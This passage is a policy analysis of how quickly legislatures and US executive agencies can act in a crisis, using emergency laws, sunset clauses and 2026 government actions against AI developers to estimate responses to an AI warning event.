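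Tommasi and colleagues support this with cross-country comparisons. Chile has more credible policies than Argentina and also adjusts better to shocks. In a wider sample, after controlling for income, region and legal origin, they found no negative relationship between stability and adaptability. They also found none between adaptability and the number of veto players, as measured by Henisz's index. These results are evidence against a simple rule that more veto players mean less adjustment. They are weaker evidence about speed, because a country can adjust well over a decade and still take a year to respond to a particular shock.

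Repeated bargaining probably helps least with a new kind of problem. Parties that have traded concessions on taxes for decades know what a concession is worth and whether the others keep their word. They lack that experience with AI, and the losses from a rule that is too strict or too weak are hard to estimate in advance.

### How long a bill takes

Research on financial crises rarely measures delay in days. Däubler's *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* does so for ordinary legislation. It covers bills on pensions, family benefits, care for the elderly and similar entitlements in Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1987 and 2003. Of 600 bills, Däubler analysed the 341 that came from the cabinet or from members of the governing parties, and measured the time from introduction to adoption.

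Almost 96 per cent of cabinet bills became law, compared with about 25 per cent of bills from governing-party members. Veto players slowed only the members' bills, which took longer and were less likely to pass when the coalition had more parties or when the parties stood further apart on taxes and spending. A second chamber delayed these bills only when the opposition controlled it and the bill needed its approval. Neither condition alone had a clear effect, which fits the principle that a veto point matters only if someone wants to use it.

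Cabinet bills passed at much the same speed whatever the number of parties, because the cabinet had settled its disagreements before introducing a bill. Däubler measures time from a bill's introduction, so his results would not include months of earlier argument between ministers. For an AI rule, those months would count towards the response time.

The United States has no equivalent of a cabinet bill, since only members of Congress can introduce legislation. The FRONTIER Act resembles the slower group in that its sponsors introduced it without first getting the agreement of everyone who could block it. A bill that the White House and the leaders of both chambers had already negotiated would come closer to a cabinet bill, and might pass quickly after a long period without public action.

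### The lockdowns of March 2020

Many governments faced similar decisions at once during COVID-19, and those with fewer veto players did not consistently lock down sooner. Italy's prime minister, who led a four-party coalition, announced a national lockdown on 9 March 2020, when the country had reported more than 400 deaths. In Germany, a federation with a coalition government, the chancellor and the leaders of the 16 states agreed on common limits to social contact on 22 March, with fewer than 100 deaths reported. The United Kingdom had a single-party government with a large majority, which should have made it the quickest of the three, but it announced its lockdown on 23 March, after more than 300 deaths.

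Three countries are too few to settle the question, and the virus reached them at different times, but the comparison shows how a government can avoid the delay the theory predicts. None of the three waited for its parliament to vote on the lockdown itself. Ministers and state governments issued orders under legal powers they already held or had recently taken, so coalition partners and second chambers had no bill to block. German federalism also allowed a quick response, because the states could act without waiting for Berlin. Bavaria announced its own lockdown two days before the national agreement.

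In such crises, a parliament's veto matters less than whether the law already gives someone the power to act, as Philippine law did for the central bank in 1997.

### What carries over to AI

In all these crises, nobody could reasonably deny the event, because anyone could see exchange rates falling and health ministries reported deaths every day. Politicians argued about the remedy and who should pay for it, but the evidence had already moved even reluctant veto players some way towards action.

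A capability jump may come with much weaker evidence than past crises did. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the first account of the danger came from Anthropic itself. A sceptical senator could suspect that the company was marketing its model, or seeking rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. In the earlier worked example, the outcome depended on how far the event moved the sceptic, and a company's own report is likely to move a sceptic only a little. A legislature with many veto players would therefore probably respond to an AI warning event more slowly than past crises suggest.

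The politicians who can block a rule would also feel less pressure to give way. A banking collapse threatens their voters' savings within days, but a model that could help someone attack a power grid harms nobody until someone uses it, and by then it is too late for a rule to prevent the attack.

Governments with few veto players face the opposite danger, which is acting too hastily. Indonesia's first measures were so severe that they probably caused much of the trouble in its banks, and no other institution could make Suharto reconsider. A government that can regulate overnight might impose a strict AI rule based on one company's tests, then withdraw it when other researchers fail to reproduce the results. Quick independent testing would reduce both risks by giving sceptics better reason to change their minds and hasty governments a chance to find mistakes before they act.

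## How fast have legislatures passed emergency laws?

Even a legislature with many veto points can pass a major law within days. On 9 March 1933, the US Congress passed a bill to reopen the country's banks on the same day it received the text. After other crises, Congress took a year or more to legislate, or never did. The table shows the number of days from the event named in each row to the date the bill became law.

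| Law | Event | Enacted | Days | Votes | Who drafted the text | Sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act (US) | Michigan closes its banks, 14 Feb 1933 | 9 Mar 1933 | 23 | House voice vote; Senate 73–7 | Treasury staff, before and after the change of president | No |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 Sept 2001 | 26 Oct 2001 | 45 | House 357–66; Senate 98–1 | Justice Department, then congressional leaders | Some surveillance powers, end of 2005 |
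| Bank rescue (US) | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 Sept 2008 | 3 Oct 2008 | 18 | House 205–228, then Senate 74–25 and House 263–171 | Treasury, then congressional leaders | Power to buy assets, end of 2009 unless extended |
| CARES Act (US) | World Health Organization declares a pandemic, 11 Mar 2020 | 27 Mar 2020 | 16 | Senate 96–0; House voice vote | Senate Republicans, then both parties and the Treasury | Many programmes |
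| Coronavirus Act (UK) | Same | 25 Mar 2020 | 14 | No recorded votes | Government, from a draft for pandemic flu | Two years for most powers |
| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act (UK) | Owner proposes closing furnaces, 27 Mar 2025 | 12 Apr 2025 | 16 | Unopposed | Government | No |
| Ban on most semi-automatic guns (New Zealand) | Christchurch attack, 15 Mar 2019 | 11 Apr 2019 | 27 | 119–1 | Government | No |
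| Antiterrorism Act (US) | Oklahoma City bombing, 19 Apr 1995 | 24 Apr 1996 | 371 | Senate 91–8; House 293–133 | Administration, then Congress | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 Sept 2008 | 21 Jul 2010 | 674 | House 237–192; Senate 60–39 | Treasury plan, rewritten by committees | No |
| Background checks for gun buyers (US) | Sandy Hook school shooting, 14 Dec 2012 | Never | – | Senate 54–46, with 60 needed | Two senators, one from each party | – |

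Most of the fast cases look slower if the count starts at the first warning. The US government announced its first COVID-19 case on 21 January 2020, 66 days before the CARES Act, and Congress passed no law about the virus until 6 March. Bear Stearns, another investment bank, collapsed six months before Lehman Brothers. An AI warning event comes, by definition, before the worst harm, so it resembles January 2020 more than March. Of the fast cases, only the British steel act passed before any serious harm had occurred.

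### How the fastest laws got through

Every state had closed its banks or limited withdrawals by the morning of Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration on 4 March 1933. Roosevelt closed all banks nationwide from 6 March and called Congress back for the 9th. Treasury staff had prepared the emergency banking bill while Herbert Hoover was still president, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. Francis Awalt, who then ran the agency that supervised national banks, took part. His *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* describes officials of the old and new administrations working side by side, though the two presidents got on badly.

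Financial History (2023) reports that the House considered the bill for less than two hours and the Senate for less than seven, and that Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 that night. Many members never had a chance to read it. Section 1 of the law, formally *An Act To provide relief in the existing national emergency in banking*, approved the orders that Roosevelt and the Treasury had already issued under existing powers since 4 March.

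The PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, took longer because Congress argued about it. The Bush administration circulated its proposals eight days after the attacks. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved its own version on 3 October, but House leaders replaced it with one closer to the Senate's. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposed the bill, complained that the White House and the Justice Department were increasing pressure on Congress to pass something close to their draft. The final bill reached the House on 23 October. According to ProPublica's record, the House debated it for one hour under suspension of the rules, and the Senate then passed it without amendment.

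On 20 September 2008, five days after Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury asked Congress for up to $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. Its proposal was about three pages long and barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. On 29 September the House rejected a much longer version by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9 per cent that day. The Senate added tax breaks unrelated to the banks and passed the bill on 1 October. The House passed it on 3 October, with 58 more votes in favour than on 29 September. Fear of a worse crash and the added concessions both played a part, but we can't tell from the votes alone how much each mattered.

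The CARES Act, a pandemic aid package of roughly $2 trillion, also stalled briefly. Senate Democrats blocked a vote twice, on 22 and 23 March, while they bargained for more money for hospitals and the unemployed and for closer oversight of loans to companies. The Senate then passed the bill 96 to 0. In the House, one Republican, Thomas Massie, threatened to demand a recorded vote, and more than 200 members had to travel to Washington so that enough would be present to prevent it.

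The steel case began when Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, proposed closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that make steel from raw materials. The furnaces were running short of supplies, and a furnace that goes cold is very costly to restart. When talks with Jingye failed, ministers recalled Parliament for a Saturday sitting. Ghazi's *Anything but Ironclad* reports that the government published the five-page bill less than two hours before the debates began. The Commons spent under three hours on it and the Lords under four. LBC's *Parliament approves emergency powers to take control of Scunthorpe steelworks* (2025) reported that afternoon that both Houses had passed it unopposed, and Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Lords made no amendments.

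### Text that already existed

In most of the fast cases, officials had drafted all or much of the bill before legislators met. The British government had written a bill for an influenza pandemic after an exercise in 2016, and it drew on that draft for the Coronavirus Act. In 1974 Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. The law professor Clive Walker later told a parliamentary inquiry that the Home Office had drawn up plans for the law in 1973.

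The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) studied British bills that governments had hurried through Parliament. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the committee about preparations that began in 1969, when trouble was growing in Northern Ireland. The government's chief legal drafter wrote some provisions in advance, along with a handbook called *The Passage of Bills with Unusual Expedition*. The government did not need them until 1973, when an emergency bill depended on them.

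Congress has a comparable resource in the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors have already agreed on a text. But a prepared draft may not cover the danger that arrives. Representative Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models, which would have reopened negotiations on the bill.

### An executive that asks

Presidents or ministers wanted all of the fast laws. In Britain, the government's support is nearly enough by itself to pass a law quickly. Eric Metcalfe of the human rights group JUSTICE told the Lords committee that he knew of no case in the previous 20 or 30 years in which Parliament had refused a government's request to fast-track a bill. Governments seldom ask for what they expect Parliament to refuse, so this record overstates Parliament's willingness to act quickly. The Lords can also decline to hurry. The committee found six bills from 1983 to 1996 that the Commons passed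 in a day and the Lords then took at a normal pace.

American presidents have no such control, but in a crisis Congress tends to work from their drafts. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, found that Congress followed the same broad pattern in 2001 and 2008, delegating large new powers to the executive. They attribute the pattern to politics rather than to legal or constitutional constraints.

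Legislatures have sometimes kept limits on the executive when passing emergency laws. Vermeule's *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (2008) sets out the common worry that frightened legislators give the executive unchecked power. In 2008 Congress released the $700 billion for the bank rescue in instalments, created bodies to oversee the spending and allowed some court review. In 2001 the final Patriot Act kept a version of the House's sunset provision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Legislation* (2001). After the London bombings of July 2005, British MPs voted down the Blair government's plan to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge and accepted 28 days instead. That law passed almost nine months after the bombings.

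### A cost that rises every day

The response to the Oklahoma City bombing, compared with the PATRIOT Act, suggests that an existing draft and a willing president are not enough to make Congress act quickly. The bomb killed 168 people at a federal building in April 1995. President Clinton's administration had sent Congress a counterterrorism bill two months earlier. The bill mostly gave the government powers, and the president wanted it passed, but it still took 371 days after the bombing to become law. In March 1996, supporters of gun rights and of civil liberties combined to strip several police powers from the House version. During the 2001 debate on the PATRIOT Act, one speaker in the Congressional Record noted with satisfaction that Congress was finishing months sooner than it had after Oklahoma City.

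The size of the attack explains part of the difference, since almost 3,000 people died on 11 September. The threat also seemed to continue, whereas the police had the Oklahoma bomber in custody within hours. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax were arriving at senators' offices, and House leaders closed House offices for several days. Members who might have held out for a better bill were themselves suffering some of the harm from delay, and the war-of-attrition model predicts quick agreement under that condition.

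In the banking cases, anyone could see the harm from delay in closed branches or falling share prices. At Scunthorpe, the furnaces had only days of supplies left, and delay meant an irreversible loss. A deadline like this can move a legislature before the harm arrives, so the steel act may be the most useful precedent for AI. It applies only to warning events that come with a date, which a high score on a hacking test does not. One example would be a developer's announcement that it will release a dangerous model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, on a particular day, since no law could recall them afterward.

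Politicians can also treat a problem that has no deadline as if it had one. In 1991, after several severe dog attacks, the British government had the Commons pass the Dangerous Dogs Bill in one sitting, on a timetable that ran until four in the morning. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told a House of Lords committee that nobody had seriously expected another attack within the next day or two. Kenneth Baker, the home secretary responsible for the bill, replied that he would have had no answer if a dog had killed another child that July.

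### Money and powers before duties

After Lehman's collapse, Congress took 18 days to give the Treasury money to support the banks and 674 days to impose new duties on them through the Dodd-Frank Act. Although the same shock led to both laws, voters elected a new president and a new Congress between them.

Laws that grant money or powers let legislators postpone their hardest arguments. Legislators can authorise a minister to act without settling exactly how, or spend borrowed money without settling who will eventually pay. But a law that imposes duties has to define which companies it covers, what they must do and what happens if they don't, and each definition gives somebody a reason to object. The rescue may also have slowed the reform by calming the markets, which made it easier for opponents to wait.

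The Obama administration published its plan for financial reform in June 2009. The House passed a bill that December, and the Senate passed its own the following May. Senator Scott Brown, a Massachusetts Republican whose vote the Democrats needed to end debate, objected to a $19 billion charge on large financial firms, and the negotiators removed it after they had supposedly finished. The bill then passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes. Regulators still had to write almost 400 rules to carry it out. One of them, the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, did not fully bind most banks until July 2015, nearly seven years after Lehman failed.

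Three fast laws did create duties. The PATRIOT Act added requirements for banks to check their customers' identities and guard against money laundering. Legislators took many of these from proposals that predated the attacks, and including them in a terrorism bill helped them pass. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons in 27 days and paid owners to hand them in. Its parliament has a single chamber, the main opposition party agreed, and gun owners there were much less organised than in the United States. In Britain, the steel act makes it a crime to disobey the business secretary's orders to keep a plant running.

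The steel act created a binding duty quickly by letting the minister decide what that duty would be. A similar AI law could let an official order a developer to withhold or withdraw a model, and would be much shorter than a law setting out audits for the whole industry. It would also give that official wide discretion. Ghazi points out that the steel act requires no parliamentary scrutiny of the minister's orders, even though breaking one is a criminal offence.

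### The crises that produced no law

A list of emergency laws makes legislatures look faster than they are, because it leaves out crises that led to no law. The Lords committee's inquiry lists bills fast-tracked since 1974, including responses to terrorism, bank failures and crises in Northern Ireland, but it doesn't show how often a government wanted a quick law and gave up. Many of the bills also had little to do with emergencies. One corrected a mistake that had made owners of holiday caravans liable for a local tax, and another allowed the government to contract out the printing of regulations. These passed quickly because few people objected, much as Immergut would expect.

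Choosing events instead of laws gives a fairer picture. The five deadliest mass shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2022 led to these federal laws:

| Shooting | Law that followed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech, 16 April 2007 | Better records for background checks | 267 |
| Sandy Hook, 14 December 2012 | None | – |
| Orlando, 12 June 2016 | None | – |
| Las Vegas, 1 October 2017 | None | – |
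| Sutherland Springs, 5 November 2017 | Better records for background checks, in a spending bill | 138 |

Congress passed no law after three of the five shootings, so the typical outcome was no law. The two laws that did pass improved the records used in existing background checks and left the rules on who needs a check almost unchanged. A list of well-known gun laws would suggest a much faster response, because it would probably feature the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which President Biden signed in June 2022, 32 days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

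The vote after Sandy Hook failed at the stage Krehbiel's theory would predict. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported wider checks. On 17 April 2013, the amendment got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported it but voted no because Senate rules let only someone on the winning side ask for a second vote. Counting him, supporters were five votes short, and the Senate never held that second vote.

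Because of this selection problem, the fast cases show that quick laws usually had a draft, a willing executive, visible harm from delay and a focus on money or powers, but not how often bills with all four failed. The bank rescue bill had all four when the House rejected it by 23 votes on 29 September 2008. It got a second vote within days because the markets reacted at once. Few AI warning events would have such immediate consequences for voting no.

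### What haste cost

The most obvious drawback of such speed is that members vote on provisions they have not read. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* (2009), the public had no access to the final text before the 2001 votes, and members had almost none.

Haste also tempts officials to add measures that aren't urgent. Chilcot told the Lords committee that the temptation to add one or two proposals "from the back pocket" to a fast-moving emergency bill is nearly irresistible. In 1998, after a bomb killed 29 people in Omagh, Parliament passed new terrorism powers in two days, including a long-planned offence of conspiring to commit crimes abroad. One of the main provisions made it easier to convict people of belonging to a banned group on a senior police officer's word. By 2009, prosecutors in England and Wales knew of no case that had used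 that provision.

After the attacks of 11 September, Britain's Parliament took a month to pass a law that included powers to freeze assets. In 2008 the government used these powers in a way few people had expected, to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank. The same law allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. After Britain's highest court ruled in 2004 that this breached human rights law, the government rushed a replacement through Parliament in 17 days because the old powers were about to lapse.

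The evidence that fast laws are generally worse than slow ones is weaker than these stories suggest. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the committee that rushed legislation is invariably bad, but the only fast-tracked law its witness could name as redundant or unworkable was the Dangerous Dogs Act. Baroness Royall, then leader of the House of Lords, said that some of the hurried laws had been very good. Plenty of slow laws also turn out badly, and nobody has compared the two groups systematically.

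### Temporary powers that lasted

The 1974 terrorism act was meant to be temporary, and its powers would lapse unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament did so year after year, and many of the act's provisions became part of a permanent law in 2000. Baker told the committee that the annual debates were a valuable check. Brice Dickson, a law professor, disagreed because the debates were short and MPs received little evidence of how the police had used the powers.

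Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act had a similar history. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that the government could previously ask a special court for records from only four kinds of business, including vehicle rental firms. It also needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 covered "any tangible thing" and at first required the government only to state that it wanted the records for an intelligence or terrorism investigation.

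Congress set section 215 of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it to February 2006 and again to the end of 2009. It next extended the section by two months, by a year and by three months, and in 2011 by another four years. Some of these extensions were part of larger bills, including the defence spending act for 2010. In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it a day later with new limits on what the government could collect. Congress had first granted the power for about four years, but after at least eight extensions it had lasted for more than 18.

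Section 215 of the Patriot Act expired in March 2020 because the House and Senate did not agree on an extension. The House passed a three-year extension with modest reforms that month, but the Senate did not pass it before the deadline, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. On 16 March, a day after the section expired, the Senate approved a 77-day stopgap (Congressional Record, 2020). The House never passed the stopgap, and Congress has not revived the section since. The government could still use the section for investigations that had begun before the deadline.

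A sunset clause reverses the effect of gridlock, because the law expires unless the veto players agree to keep it. For 18 years they either preferred renewal or accepted it as part of a bill they wanted, but in 2020 they could not agree on terms.

### Safeguards for fast laws

The Lords committee accepted that Parliament must sometimes legislate quickly, but recommended that a minister explain to the House why each part of a fast-tracked bill is urgent and whether existing law would be enough. It also wanted a presumption that such bills contain a sunset clause, and a review of each law within two years. The government accepted that it should explain its reasons (UK Parliament, *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations*, 2010), but it has not always included a sunset clause.

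The Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and allowed MPs to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. MPs who reviewed it later objected that Parliament could not amend individual provisions after the act had passed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*. In *Business and Planning Bill illustrates challenges of fast-track law-making* (July 2020), the Lords committee warned ministers against using the pandemic to hurry through permanent changes in planning and business law, and asked for those measures to expire as well.

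The steel act has no sunset clause. Peers proposed two versions of one but did not push for a vote, because the minister promised regular updates to Parliament. According to Hansard, Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained in the Lords debate that the government had not answered the committee's question about a sunset clause. The omission mattered less than she feared. The government nationalised British Steel on 16 July 2026, 15 months after the steel act passed, under a new act that had received royal assent that week. The bill that MPs debated in June included the repeal of the 2025 act.

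In February 2008, the UK Parliament took three days to pass a law that let the Treasury nationalise the failed bank Northern Rock. The emergency powers would expire after a year, so ministers had to return with a full banking bill, which spent almost three months in the Lords. The government met the deadline because it had a majority and wanted a permanent law.

Congress would have more trouble following that example with AI. It could quickly pass a short emergency law that expires after a year, and use that year to write a better one. But developers who disliked both laws would need to block the replacement at only one veto point, and the emergency rules would still expire on schedule.

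## What can a US president or agency do without a new law?

A president can use powers that Congress has already granted, and some of them work within hours. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and that night the company withdrew its two most powerful models from every customer worldwide. But Congress did not write any of these powers with AI models in mind, and each covers only part of what a developer does, such as its exports or its sales to the government.

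### Executive orders and the Defense Production Act

An executive order can take effect as soon as the president signs it, but it directs federal agencies, not companies. Under the order of 2 June 2026, for example, agencies must set up a scheme for developers who volunteer their models for testing. An order of December 2025 against state AI laws also works through federal agencies. A president can bind a developer only by using a power that an existing statute provides.

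In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to require reports from AI developers. Congress passed the act in 1950 to steer industry towards military needs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), companies building especially large models had to give the government details of their training, their cybersecurity and the results of their safety tests. The White House announced on 29 January 2024, 91 days after the order, that the requirement was in effect. It was binding, since the act punishes a wilful refusal to report with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. But a developer could report alarming test results and still release the model.

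President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but had not finished it, so the duty ended without a vote in Congress, less than 15 months after Biden signed the order.

It is unclear whether the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) for more than collecting reports. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that the act is a collection of separate powers, some narrow and some potentially broad, though people often mistake it for a power to take over industry. The Mercatus Center notes that the act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security. An official could therefore argue that it covers a model able to attack power grids.

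The harder problem is that the act's strongest provisions are for making companies supply things. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026 to force the company to provide its model without restrictions. A safety rule would instead make a company withhold a model. A Lawfare analysis of whether a president could order the vetting of new models found three candidate statutes and quickly dismissed all but this one.

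### Emergency economic powers

One of the two statutes that Lawfare dismissed was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets them block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests. Most American sanctions rest on it. It can also take effect quickly. President Trump used it to put tariffs on Chinese goods in an order signed on 1 February 2025, and importers had to pay them three days later.

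On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court reasoned that the act allows a president to "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives the separate power to tax to Congress. By then the tariffs on China had been in force for 381 days. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in May and August 2025 but let the government keep collecting them during the appeals. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* puts the amount collected at more than $130 billion and says the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another statute within hours of the ruling.

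The ruling concerned taxation, so it does not decide whether "regulate" could cover access to an AI model. Other limits in IEEPA matter more here. The law gives a president no general power over an American company's dealings with American customers. An amendment also protects the exchange of "informational materials" with foreigners, and those materials might include a model's answers.

### Export controls

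Export law came closest to a binding AI safety rule in 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or ask for comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

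The June letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials had heard that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws, but it obeyed.

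BIS can send these letters without sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for new models and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back. These promises fall between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule, because Anthropic faces no set penalty for breaking them but could lose its foreign customers again.

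Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law controls "technology", meaning information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answers could count if they help someone build a cyberweapon. He was less sure that this argument could justify cutting off all foreign access.

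*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, makes the opposing argument. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if it "releases" that technology. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or source code, so the company has released neither. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, and the regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

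Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export law. Also, one of the regulations the department cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court decided the question.

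BIS can also issue export rules for a whole industry without inviting comments first, because Congress exempted them from the usual procedure. Its October 2022 controls on advanced chips took full effect within two weeks of their announcement. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 rule restricting exports of chips and model weights, gave companies 120 days to comply with most of its requirements. Two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

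### Skipping public comment

Most agencies have to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and then issue the final version. This process often takes more than a year. The "good cause" exception lets an agency skip these steps when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often call the result an interim final rule. The Transportation Department used one on 3 October 2025 to change its programme for disadvantaged businesses immediately, according to the law firm Schwabe.

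An agency that invokes good cause can issue a rule sooner, but it still needs a statute that covers the subject, as the COVID-19 vaccine rules showed. President Biden announced them on 9 September 2021, and agencies issued two of the main ones 57 days later without first taking public comment. For one, which covered staff at hospitals and clinics that took federal health money, the agency relied on good cause. The other required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, under an emergency power in workplace safety law. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court allowed the first rule. It blocked the second because Congress had given the workplace safety agency authority over dangers at work, not over public health in general.

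An AI rule would face the same question. An agency that regulates banks or power grids could probably tell its own industry how to use a dangerous model, but no agency has a statute that plainly covers the safety of frontier models themselves.

### Government contracts

The government can choose its suppliers, so it can set conditions for any developer that wants its business. It could require safety tests, but in the best-known recent example it tried to remove developers' restrictions on how their AI is used. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to agree.

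On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that might expose it to sabotage or spying. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March, five days after the announcement. It sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute, and got opposite results.

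Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, 181 days after the announcement. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. The government had weakened its case by acting quickly. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, and the Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors.

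The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry about a restricted model shutting down during a military operation. The court also rejected the retaliation claim. In April the same judges had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

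Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Even if he is right, the power only governs who may supply the government. Anthropic could still sell to everyone else, though it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. A developer willing to give up federal contracts could ignore a safety condition in them.

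### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can also order companies to hand over information for a general study. In January 2024, it sent such orders about AI partnerships to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its staff published a report a year later. Claims Journal (2025) notes that such studies can take years.

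An agency can also investigate particular companies. By 5 October 2026 the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, were for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

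A company must answer the FTC's demands for information or challenge them, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. Requiring the company to make a model safer would take a settlement or a successful lawsuit, usually many months later. To win, the FTC would have to show that the company had treated consumers deceptively or unfairly. The FTC's authority over deceptive practices also makes some voluntary commitments partly enforceable. A developer may be deceiving its customers if it advertises a safeguard and secretly drops it, but probably isn't if it drops the safeguard openly.

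### Fewer checks before, more checks after

The table lists each power with an example of how fast officials have used it. Each count of days starts at the government's decision or announcement, so it excludes any time officials took to notice a danger and agree on a response.

| Power | What officials can do | Days, with example | Can it bind a frontier developer? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
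| Executive order | Direct federal agencies | 0 | Not directly | Any later president; courts |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information; make firms put government orders first | 91 (model reports, 2023–24) | Yes, to report; doubtful for withholding a model | Any later president, as in January 2025; courts |
| IEEPA | Block or regulate dealings with foreign interests | 3 (tariffs on China, 2025) | Only in foreign dealings | Courts, as with tariffs after 381 days; the president |
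| Export letter to one firm | Require a licence immediately | 0 (Anthropic, 2026) | Yes, for foreign access, if courts accept that access is an export | Commerce, as after 18 days; courts |
| Export rule without comment | Require licences across an industry | Up to 14 (chips, 2022) | Yes, for exports | Any later administration, as in May 2025 |
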